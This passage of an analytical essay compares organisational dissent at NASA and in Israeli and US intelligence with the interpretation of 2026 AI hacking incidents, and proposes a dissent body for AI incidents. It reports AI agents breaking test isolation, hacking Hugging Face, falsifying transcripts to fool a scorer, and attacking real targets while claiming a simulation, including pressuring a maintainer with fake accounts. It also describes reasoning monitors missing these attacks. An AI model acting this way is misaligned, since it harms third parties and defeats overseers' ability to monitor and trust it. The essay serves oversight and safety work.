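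The letter included complaints that no chief engineer could settle, such as those about cancelled missions and cuts to science. But the safety panel shared its concern about technical authority. In February 2026 the panel listed technical authority among the connected pressures on NASA, alongside staffing, budgets and the way it buys spacecraft (NASA). The panel praised NASA's leaders for improving risk management in a turbulent year. It also recommended that NASA write contracts that give its engineers enough access to judge the risks, and make it mandatory to declare a mishap or close call whenever an anomaly affects the safety of a crew or spacecraft.

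The second recommendation would do the most for dissenters. An engineer now has to persuade managers that an event is serious before anyone independent will investigate it. Under a mandatory rule, a loss of control near the station would automatically start an investigation, without anyone first weighing the programme's reputation. Much would still depend on who decides whether an anomaly affects safety.

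Isaacman has accepted much of the panel's criticism. He wants to rebuild NASA's own engineering skills, partly by turning contractors into civil servants, which should help the technical authorities judge a company's data independently. But the 2026 reorganisation, which made Kshatriya chief engineer as well as associate administrator, seems to make those authorities less independent. The associate administrator oversees the parts of NASA that run its missions, so one person below the administrator now heads both the programmes and the engineering authority meant to check them. An engineer with power over both sides could quickly end a quarrel like the one over Starliner, which Isaacman blamed partly on senior leaders who kept their distance. However, the Columbia board had wanted engineering authority kept separate from programme management.

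### How far each warning travelled

Starliner involved two warnings, one about launching with the thrusters and one about returning with them. NASA handled the two warnings very differently.

| Step | Launching Starliner with a crew | Returning the crew in Starliner | Flying Orion's heat shield with a crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | Yes, by tests before 2019 and failures in 2022 | Yes, in many heated meetings | Yes, in public, by former astronauts and others |
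| Recorded | Yes, but as an accepted risk | Poorly, until investigators held interviews in 2025 | Yes, by the critics themselves and the press |
| Delivered | In a form that understated the danger | Yes, at the August review | Yes, to the administrator in person |
| Answered | Yes, with weak reasons | Yes, with good ones | Yes, in detail, but after the decision |
| Acted on | No | Yes, the capsule returned empty | No, though NASA had already changed the re-entry path |
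| Reopened | Only after thrusters failed with a crew on board | Kept open for eleven weeks | Partly, through the inspection after the flight |

Doubts about Starliner's thrusters did not stop its launch in June 2024, but in August they led NASA to decide against bringing the crew home in the capsule. The engineers had better evidence by then, but waiting also had different consequences. Before the launch, more tests would have further delayed a programme that was already years late. After the docking, Wilmore and Williams were safe on the station and could go home another way, so the doubters could ask for more data without having to stop a launch. Critics of Orion's heat shield were in a harder position, because the uncrewed test they wanted would have required NASA to take the crew off Artemis II, which was also running late.

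## Does it help to assign someone to disagree?

The engineers who doubted Starliner's thrusters believed their objections, whereas the writer of an ipcha paper is assigned a case he may not believe. Researchers have been comparing versions of these two kinds of dissent in small groups for about fifty years. Management researchers have mostly found that assigning someone to object helps, while psychologists have found that an assigned objector is a poor substitute for someone who actually disagrees.

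### Assigned dissent compared with none

*Conflict Management in Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus-Based Decision Making Approaches* (Tung and Quaddus, 2001) describes the three methods that the management experiments usually compare. In devil's advocacy, half of a group writes a plan and the other half looks for faults in it. The first half then revises the plan until both halves accept it. In dialectical inquiry, the second half writes a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. The two halves then debate and settle on one plan. In the consensus method, the whole group works on a single plan and nobody has to oppose it.

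In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus in groups of MBA students solving a written business case. Judges rated the recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Both methods with built-in conflict produced better work than consensus, and dialectical inquiry was better than devil's advocacy at bringing out assumptions. But the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were keener to keep working together, which matters to an organisation whose staff have to argue with each other every week.

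Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using either conflict method did significantly better than the average of their own members, while consensus groups did not. Having to argue apparently helped the groups use what their members knew, which may explain their better work.

Later results were less clear. *The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) kept the 1986 design but replaced the written case with a computerised business game, played by sixteen groups of four students and eight groups of four managers. The groups using dialectical inquiry spent the most on factories and research, and this time the players preferred conflict to consensus. The experimenters treated higher spending as a sign of better long-term planning, which it may not be, and only two groups of managers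 tried each method. *A Comparison of Three Group Decision-Making Strategies* found no significant differences in decision quality, the amount of conflict or commitment to the result. It had 72 undergraduates in twelve groups, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

Charles Schwenk, who had run some of the early experiments, concluded from a 1989 meta-analysis that neither devil's advocacy nor dialectical inquiry was better than the other. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies and found that experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry.

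The experiments support using a devil's advocate when the planners have to deal with each valid criticism before the group can finish, as in the procedure that Tung and Quaddus describe. Aman has a similar rule on replies to ipcha papers but has not always enforced it. The experiments are much weaker evidence for using a reviewer whom everyone is free to ignore.

### Assigned dissent compared with the real thing

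The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted the value of devil's advocates for years before she began testing them at Berkeley in 1998. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) gives her account. In the first experiment, four people sat at a partitioned table and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for an injured person, choosing from eight ranges, from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Everyone initially favoured less than $150,000.

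Each participant then read messages that seemed to come from the other three but were written by the experimenters. Two of the three agreed with her. The third also agreed in some groups, but in others argued for a high award, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a real dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more support for the position they already held.

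In the second experiment of *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds. An accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every group. In one version she was a real dissenter. In the other three, the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and the group knew she agreed with her assigned position, knew she disagreed, or did not know what she thought. The participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Only the real dissenter led them to suggest more solutions, and more creative ones. It made no difference what the devil's advocate believed.

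The devil's advocate who openly believed her own case held the same view as the real dissenter and used the same words, yet asking her to play a part removed the benefit. Nemeth suggests that people treat a role-player differently because they cannot hope to change her mind, and because playing a part takes no courage. If the same is true in a ministry, the head of the Review Department could not have made his September 2023 papers more effective merely by adding that he believed them.

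There are reasons for caution. Neither experiment had a right answer that the dissenter could help people find, and a longer list of solutions does not necessarily lead to a better decision. Showing that three conditions are alike also requires a large experiment. Nemeth is herself an advocate of dissent, and her book *In Defense of Troublemakers* argues for speaking up against the majority, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*.

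The experiment in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) is closer to intelligence work because it measured what information people looked for. The participants were 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three initially favoured the same option, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already like, and a real difference of opinion prevented this better than a devil's advocate did. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, presumably because groups with a real split felt less sure of themselves and were more willing to look at contrary evidence.

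This result is easy to reconcile with the management research, which compared a devil's advocate with no opposition, because an assigned objector can be better than none and still worse than a sincere one. Nemeth's results are harder to reconcile with that research, since they suggest that an assigned objector may do no good and may even entrench the majority.

Genuine and assigned dissent may work best together. In another experiment, groups of three repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. They became less inclined to keep backing a failing choice when members had disagreed from the start and one also played devil's advocate.

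Real disagreement doesn't always help either. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus gave each member of a group different pieces of the relevant information, and found that disagreement didn't help. Aman had a similar problem in 2023, when the Review Department and V. each held half of the case about Hamas.

### Why a laboratory is unlike a ministry

Most of the groups in the experiments were made up of students, and some of the tasks were very different from warning of war. In a 1980 experiment by Richard Cosier and Schwenk, 96 business undergraduates predicted a company's price-earnings ratio from three financial figures. They read an expert's plan alone, with a rival plan, or with a critique. The critique was on paper, so the students didn't have to face the critic.

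Using managers as participants deals with only part of the problem. Fjermestad points out that the experiments leave out leadership, which the case and field studies include. When warnings failed at Aman and NASA, it was usually because a superior rejected them, kept them from others or did not ask about them. In a typical experiment, no member is in charge or can damage another's career. The field studies, however, usually cannot show what their leaders would have decided without the method.

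The experiments are also too short to show what happens to a reviewer's reputation. Student groups disband after one decision, whereas Aman's officers read the Review Department's papers year after year and might come to trust the department or stop paying attention to it. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) partly answers this objection by following fast-rising middle managers over time, though still in a laboratory.

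The kind of task probably matters too. Tung and Quaddus cite a 1993 study which found that devil's advocacy helps with disjunctive tasks, in which a group succeeds if any one member does, and hurts with additive tasks, in which the group's result is the sum of its members' contributions. Warning of an attack looks disjunctive, because one analyst who is right can be enough. But colleagues can often recognise the right answer to a puzzle, whereas most of the officers who controlled Aman's assessment in October 1973 could not recognise the right warning.

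### How much an objection should count

Kuperwasser thinks people discounted the Review Department in 2023 because they knew it did not necessarily hold the views it put forward. Some discounting is rational, and simple arithmetic shows how much.

Suppose a minister puts the chance of an attack at 5 per cent, and a reviewer then objects that one is coming. If the reviewer always objects, the minister learns nothing from the mere fact that the reviewer has objected again, and the chance is still 5 per cent.

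Now suppose the reviewer objects in 60 per cent of the cases where an attack is coming and 20 per cent of the cases where none is. In 1,000 cases with 50 attacks, he would object before 30 of the attacks and in 190 of the 950 cases without one. Of his 220 objections, 30 would be right, so after hearing one the minister should raise the estimated chance of an attack from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent.

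This reviewer is wrong about six times out of seven when he objects, but he is still worth listening to. If calling up some reserves costs a tenth as much as the damage it would prevent, the call-up is worth ordering whenever the chance of an attack is above 10 per cent. That chance is about 14 per cent when he objects, which is enough to justify the call-up, while a 5 per cent chance would not be.

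| Reviewer's habit | Objects if an attack is coming | Objects if none is coming | Chance of attack after an objection | Chance after he looks and does not object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always objects | 100% | 100% | 5% | Never happens |
| Objects to most things | 95% | 80% | 6% | 1% |
| Objects selectively | 60% | 20% | 14% | 3% |
| Objects rarely | 30% | 3% | 34% | 4% |

A reviewer therefore needs the right to agree. If he must always object, a minister learns nothing from an objection beyond the arguments in it. He also needs to say when he has looked and found nothing wrong, because otherwise a minister cannot tell whether the department agreed or was busy with something else. The Review Department's parallel assessments let the reviewer agree, but its ipcha papers do not. A reviewer can also be too selective. The one in the last row gets the most attention for each objection, but says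 nothing before 70 per cent of attacks.

Readers also need to know how often the reviewer objects. Ipcha papers are rare, so the Review Department may be closer to the selective reviewer than to the one who always objects. A minister who thinks the department disagrees with everything will still put the chance at 5 per cent. Showing him how often it has reviewed an assessment and agreed would help.

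The calculation treats an objection only as a signal, like a smoke alarm, but an objection also contains an argument. A reader who can check the argument can rely less on who made it. Kashi's letter about Hezbollah's missiles rested on reports that naval intelligence could look up, so it deserved an answer whatever his motives. The September 2023 papers were about what Hamas wanted, which was much harder to check, so readers had to rely more on the department's judgement.

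This also suggests that a reviewer who must always argue the other side could be kept if he said each time how strong his case was. If he found and honestly reported a strong case before 60 per cent of attacks and in 20 per cent of other cases, each such report would raise the estimated chance of an attack to 14 per cent, the same as an objection from the selective reviewer.

But the arithmetic does not explain Nemeth and colleagues' result. Their participants knew that one of the devil's advocates believed her case, so her belief should have counted as much as the real dissenter's. People may discount a devil's advocate's argument more than is reasonable because of the role itself. In that case it would help to let reviewers choose their own subjects and sign papers as their own opinion, instead of assigning them a side and asking afterwards whether they agree.

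### Can a devil's advocate make a bad decision worse?

Critics of devil's advocacy worry that it may be worse than useless, because a leader who has heard the other side and rejected it may feel surer than before and defend the decision more stubbornly. Nemeth's first experiment gives this some support, since the devil's advocate prompted people to think of more reasons for what they already believed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that confidence matters to how groups search for information, so a leader who has become more confident may also stop looking.

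Greater confidence is sometimes justified. If a selective reviewer studies the evidence and agrees with the official view, the chance of an attack falls from 5 per cent to about 3. A plan that survives a strong challenge from someone well informed also deserves more trust. A weak challenge does not justify the same confidence. If the analysts would win an argument with the reviewer nine times out of ten whether or not an attack was coming, winning it does not change the chance of an attack.

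The Catholic Church's experience shows how hard it is to tell a real challenge from a formality. After abolishing its devil's advocate, the Church invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, a fierce critic of Mother Teresa, to argue against making her a saint. It heard him and decided that his argument was irrelevant. According to Spirituality & Health, Nemeth thinks this probably led to better scrutiny of the evidence. It may have, but the Church would also have heard him and dismissed his argument if the hearing had been for show.

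The evidence that assigned dissent reassures leaders is weaker than the popularity of this worry suggests. Nemeth counted people's thoughts about a compensation award, and did not follow leaders through a series of decisions. Still, an organisation can take a simple precaution by having the leader write down the probability of danger, and what would change that estimate, before hearing the objection. If the estimate falls after every hearing, however good the objection, the leader is using the reviewer for reassurance.

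### The American attempt after 1973

American intelligence also failed to foresee the October 1973 war. On the day it began, the CIA judged in a bulletin that a military adventure would be "suicidal" for Syria's president. William Colby had become director of central intelligence, the head of the CIA and coordinator of the other intelligence agencies, about a month earlier. He told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that the analytical process needed an automatic challenge to the consensus, and asked his own staff to devise one.

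Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for the wider intelligence community, began experimenting in January 1974 by having one of his staff act as devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. He also suggested writing an artificial dissent, labelled as such, to estimates that had passed unanimously year after year. The label would have been honest, but readers would have known from it that they could ignore the dissent.

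Colby's staff finished a proposal in November 1974, based mostly on interviews with the managers whose work the new body would challenge. Most of the managers opposed it. They said analysts should argue about their differences while drafting a paper, not have another office attack it later. Some thought playing the part would push a devil's advocate towards increasingly extreme positions. One asked what a policymaker was supposed to do with a contrary view that the agencies had no reason to think correct. The staff listed options ranging from a temporary challenger to a large new office, and observed that managers were generally most willing to accept the ones least likely to have any effect.

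George Carver led the national intelligence officers, who oversaw the main estimates. In a memo titled "Devilish Advocacy" he conceded that majorities are sometimes wrong, but wrote that "it is rash to make the assumption that they are invariably wrong." This is a sound argument against requiring a reviewer to object every time. His alternative was less convincing, because he wanted the national intelligence officers to ensure open debate about estimates they oversaw themselves. Aman's re-check of its Hamas assessment in September 2023 had the same flaw.

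Richard Shryock, who had led the American inquiry into the 1973 failure, thought a challenger should mainly help analysts notice what they had overlooked, rather than send dissents to policymakers. He wanted someone who neither shared the analysts' preconceptions nor read all the daily reporting. Such a person might have questioned the conception in 1973, but would have struggled to notice what was different about that autumn's Egyptian exercise.

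In February 1975 Graham's successor, Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, sent Colby a compromise. Carver's office would appoint a senior officer as devil's advocate only when a paper was unusually important or clearly controversial, or when an error could do great harm. The officer would work on the paper throughout, and in the most dangerous cases the director or the agencies' joint board would get a written report.

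One weakness of Wilson's plan was that someone else would decide when the devil's advocate objected, so an objection would show only that the subject was important or disputed. The best idea in the plan was to have the devil's advocate also look for people across the agencies who already disagreed. In October 1973, such an officer could have found the senior analysts in Aman who expected war.

There is no known record of Colby deciding on the proposal, which seems to have lapsed. The next year his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to a different experiment after pressure from a presidential advisory board. Outside teams reworked the official estimates of Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic aims. The first two teams worked quietly and constructively. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, attacked the government's analysts in a long polemic that soon leaked.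 Its members may have believed everything they wrote, but a sincere critic who always finds the threat greater is as easy to discount as someone assigned to disagree.

Most later efforts were small until the attacks of September 2001. Two days after the attacks, George Tenet, then CIA director, ordered the creation of a Red Cell to write unconventional papers meant to provoke thought. The Defense Intelligence Agency also appointed a devil's advocate. In 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created a director of national intelligence and made the new office responsible for ensuring alternative analysis, which the law also calls red-team analysis.

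In 2005, a presidential commission on the failed assessments of Iraq's weapons went further. It wanted groups "licensed to be troublesome" and specified that they should not always take the harder line, the way Pipes's team had. The 2007 directive on analytic standards was milder and called for alternative analysis "where appropriate". An agency could probably meet that standard by adding a second scenario to a paper, even if no analyst believed it and no reader had to reply to it.

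## Who interprets AI incidents now, and who can disagree

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each disclosed that AI models had attacked real organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking skills. Nobody seriously disputed that the attacks had happened, but people disagreed about whether they showed a one-off fault, a flaw in the test, or something general about the system. Deciding what an unexpected event shows is called incident interpretation. NASA's managers faced the same kind of decision in October 2002, when they declined to class a foam loss as an anomaly.

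### The signs OpenAI saw first

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its newest models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that each work through a task without supervision. OpenAI meant to keep them apart from each other and off the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

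OpenAI later published a timeline of earlier signs. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on a shared server, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a test whose agents were using such a board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server, and responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They blocked the known flaw and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new board.

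The May observation stopped at delivery, the third step of a warning's path. OpenAI found that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. The June alert did reach people who could advise stopping the test, and they answered it. But the response in July was mainly to repair the server. Shuttle staff had similarly come to treat foam loss as something to fix between flights.

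OpenAI published two documents about the incident on 26 August, and they differ slightly on how much these signs mattered. The technical report says some of them "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have".

### Two accounts of the break-in

The same day, three outside investigators published their own account. Two worked for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked for the investigation. METR took no payment for it.

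OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could cover and agreed seven questions with them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) says that six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to cover training and remedies too, though it concedes that this could take months.

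OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on its premises and about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and raised the total to about 1,300 transcripts. They also read the agents' messages and questioned nine researchers in some depth. But they could not run the model that had done most of the damage or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

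The two accounts differ on why the agents did it. OpenAI's technical report describes an attempt to find or steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. The agents mostly wanted information from Hugging Face about how the test was scored, because they had wrongly concluded that a scorer would check how they got each answer. OpenAI's summary contains both explanations. The difference matters because developers have long known that models look up answers, whereas learning how to fool a checker is closer to evading oversight.

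The conflict over the records themselves is sharper. OpenAI states that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use different logs, but Wijk and colleagues guessed that a scorer would have used transcripts like the ones they examined.

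OpenAI also called the break-in an "outlier scenario", caused by impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. The investigators could not assess this claim because the question of a wider pattern was outside their scope. OpenAI's evidence partly contradicts the claim. Its staff found that one of the training runs behind the main model had rewarded unauthorised probing, which became more common as the run went on. In September the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested OpenAI's next model in simulations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this model attempted forbidden attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the real break-in.

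Simulations may mislead, and OpenAI found that the instructions it gives models in its products could make such behaviour more than a hundred times rarer. The tendency is probably general, and the circumstances that made it so harmful were probably unusual. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot", which is hard to reconcile with treating it only as an outlier.

Nobody had to settle these differences. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit, but OpenAI saw theirs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. It also suggested other changes, and the investigators revised the structure, emphasis and tone. They stand by their conclusions and say they noted any important removals. But they admit that some of their judgement calls reflected a worry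 about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. The Review Department has the same problem with the analysts it criticises, but Aman cannot simply opt out of having the department from one year to the next. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report criticised OpenAI for demanding such terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

One investigator published a more serious interpretation of the incident under her own name. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". OpenAI could hardly have refuted this, because there is no agreed scale for measuring that distance. It is easier to test her forecast that within six months the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside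 an AI company. Cotra had read the records and believed what she argued, but she had to use a personal blog to publish her dissent.

### Anthropic changes its reading

Anthropic revised its interpretation of a similar set of incidents in less than six weeks. On 30 July it disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems in three cases, after a configuration mistake connected a test to the internet. It described these cases as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation.

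Anthropic withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026. Its researchers had restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence the models saw. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident, behaved much the same when it was clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

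This is a good example of the sixth step, reopening a question when new evidence arrives, although no rule required it and Anthropic was correcting only itself. An outside body, METR, also helped more or less by accident, because Anthropic was gathering transcripts to show it when it found a batch that its first search had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

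METR's agreement with Anthropic is much broader than the one it had with OpenAI. It runs for eight weeks at first, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets staff share confidential information, though METR is still there at Anthropic's invitation.

### The British test

AISI had its own incident in July while testing models' hacking skills with internet access deliberately switched on and some safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people or organisations outside the test. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The project did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

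AISI's first interpretation, on 4 August, was cautious. It said that its own "evaluation design choices and specific configurations" had to some degree enabled the behaviour, according to The Record. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI was not yet sure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

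On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published a fuller analysis, and each chose its own questions. Both worked from raw records, since AISI had run the test and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the transcripts of all nine runs. Both also had a stake in the findings, because AISI was investigating its own test and Anthropic its own product. Even so, AISI had already accepted part of the responsibility, and Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports.

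AISI's researchers rebuilt the test as a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often wrote that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the incident was peculiar to one model or one badly designed test. Järviniemi and colleagues want evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

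The two analyses agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models did better. One explanation, which Anthropic had tentatively favoured in September, is better training. The other is that newer models more readily recognise a test. If the second is right, some of the improvement would disappear outside the laboratory. AISI (2026) and Anthropic had worked independently, so neither had to respond to the other's analysis.

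AISI also can't count on seeing the next model. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done so.

### Why the evidence is getting harder to read

It will be difficult to tell whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognise tests. When Anthropic simulated the situation behind its worst incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results mean for the real world.

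Suppose that in 960 of 1,000 runs, a model writes that it may be in a test. A sceptic would want to look at the other 40. If the model misbehaves in 3 per cent of runs when it does not suspect a test, those 40 would contain about one case on average, and there would be a 30 per cent chance of seeing none. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those 40 runs without writing it down.

This lets people on either side keep their opinion whatever the test shows. Someone who thinks a model is safe can attribute its bad behaviour to a belief that the situation wasn't real, and someone who thinks it is dangerous can attribute its good behaviour to a suspicion that it was being watched. Aman's officers explained away the signs of war in a similar way. The best remedy so far is to change one piece of evidence and keep the rest the same, as Anthropic did in an experiment on its own transcripts.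 If the model had attacked because it thought the targets were fake, better evidence that they were real should have made it stop sooner.

Investigators have relied heavily on models' written reasoning because it is the nearest thing they have to a witness statement. But models do not always write down everything they are thinking, and what they do write can mislead. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning, and these would have missed the worst of the company's own incidents because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic also warns that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance.

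The volume of evidence is a separate problem. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Wijk and colleagues could not read them in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, even though agents running on the same model had joined the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators saw no sign that the model was deliberately lying but could not rule it out.

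To check the investigators' findings, a dissenter would need the transcripts and a lot of computing, which is much more than Siman-Tov needed to write his papers in 1973. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied free.

### Places to argue about what evidence means

OpenAI has two standing bodies that review safety. Its Safety Advisory Group, composed of the company's own safety leaders, assesses models and their safeguards and makes recommendations to management. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety work from outside management. After the break-in, OpenAI also promised to test its models, including those only its own staff use, at every stage of development to see whether they behave as intended. AI safety researchers have proposed that developers write safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system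 is safe enough.

A safety case could help a dissenter because, like the opening paragraph of an ipcha paper, it forces someone to write down a definite claim that others can attack. It also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. How much it helps depends on whether critics outside the project can read it and whether its writers have to reply.

OpenAI has also changed its alert rules so that, for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the on-call staff in June might have had to prove that it was safe to continue. But OpenAI decides which alerts count as severe, and as the trouble built up in May and June, different teams saw signs of it weeks apart. The company's plan is meant to clarify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but it describes no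 appeal like NASA's formal dissent for an engineer who thinks one of those decisions is wrong.

Anthropic has tried something closer to peer review. In October 2025 it published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, along with critiques by METR and by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to find weaknesses in the company's safety arguments. Readers could see where informed people disagreed with the reasoning. This kind of assigned dissent is useful because the reviewers are free to agree. But the company chooses the reviewers, and such reports assess a model's risks at a particular time, so they may come too late to help interpret an ongoing incident.

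### Laws on incidents and whistleblowers

The laws mainly cover whether companies tell the authorities about incidents and whether they punish people who report dangers or offences. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state, and 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

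Before any of these duties applies, someone has to interpret the incident. Most of SB 53's categories involve death, injury or catastrophe. The category closest to the Hugging Face break-in is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to bring it out and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Whether the break-in fits is arguable. The agents falsified records, but to fool an automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff. They were in a test designed to bring out hacking, though not this sort of deception. The company would be the first to judge whether its own model's behavior qualified, much as NASA was left to decide whether Starliner's loss of control was a mishap.

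SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. Their employers may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and update them monthly on the company's response. The protection covers dangers that arise without any violation of the law, but the act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. An engineer who only thinks that colleagues have misread a transcript would struggle to meet that test.

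The EU's whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act, requires whoever receives a report to tell the whistleblower, normally within three months, what they have done or plan to do about it and why. NASA's rules do not expressly promise a dissenter that much. But the directive is for people reporting breaches of the law, and misjudging an alert is not necessarily a breach. An engineer who saw the June alert and disagreed with her colleagues because she thought the message board was a sign of something general would have had no breach to report.

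## What a dissent body for AI incidents would need

An engineer who thinks her colleagues have misread an alert needs someone who can take her interpretation seriously, test it and get an answer from the person in charge. No existing channel does all of that. The Israeli and American cases suggest eight features of a body that could do it, though nobody has tried them together and some of the precedents failed.

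### Raw logs, and a way to run the incident again

In September 2023, Israel's Review Department worked mainly from finished reports, so it missed the e-mails that would have completed its argument. A dissent body that reads only a company's summary of an AI incident would have the same weakness.

Wijk and colleagues ran into a milder version of this at OpenAI. The first transcripts they received came from OpenAI's searches for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. Such searches mostly find agents that did what the searcher already suspects. On their last visit, the investigators received a much larger set, selected by whether an agent had used the main message board. To check how complete it was, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well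 over 95 per cent of the relevant activity there. A dissent body should have the right to make this kind of check, because otherwise it can't tell how much it hasn't seen.

The dissent body should also be able to run the model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of the attack, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was sensible for a model that had just broken into another company, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the incident with altered evidence, as Anthropic did with its own. A sealed copy that only investigators could start, on a closed network, would be a better compromise.

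Developers would have to plan for an investigation before anything went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that they keep logs of agents' activity, system documentation and information about the tools the agents used, and make them available to investigators. At OpenAI, system resets had wiped parts of many transcripts, and the transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them.

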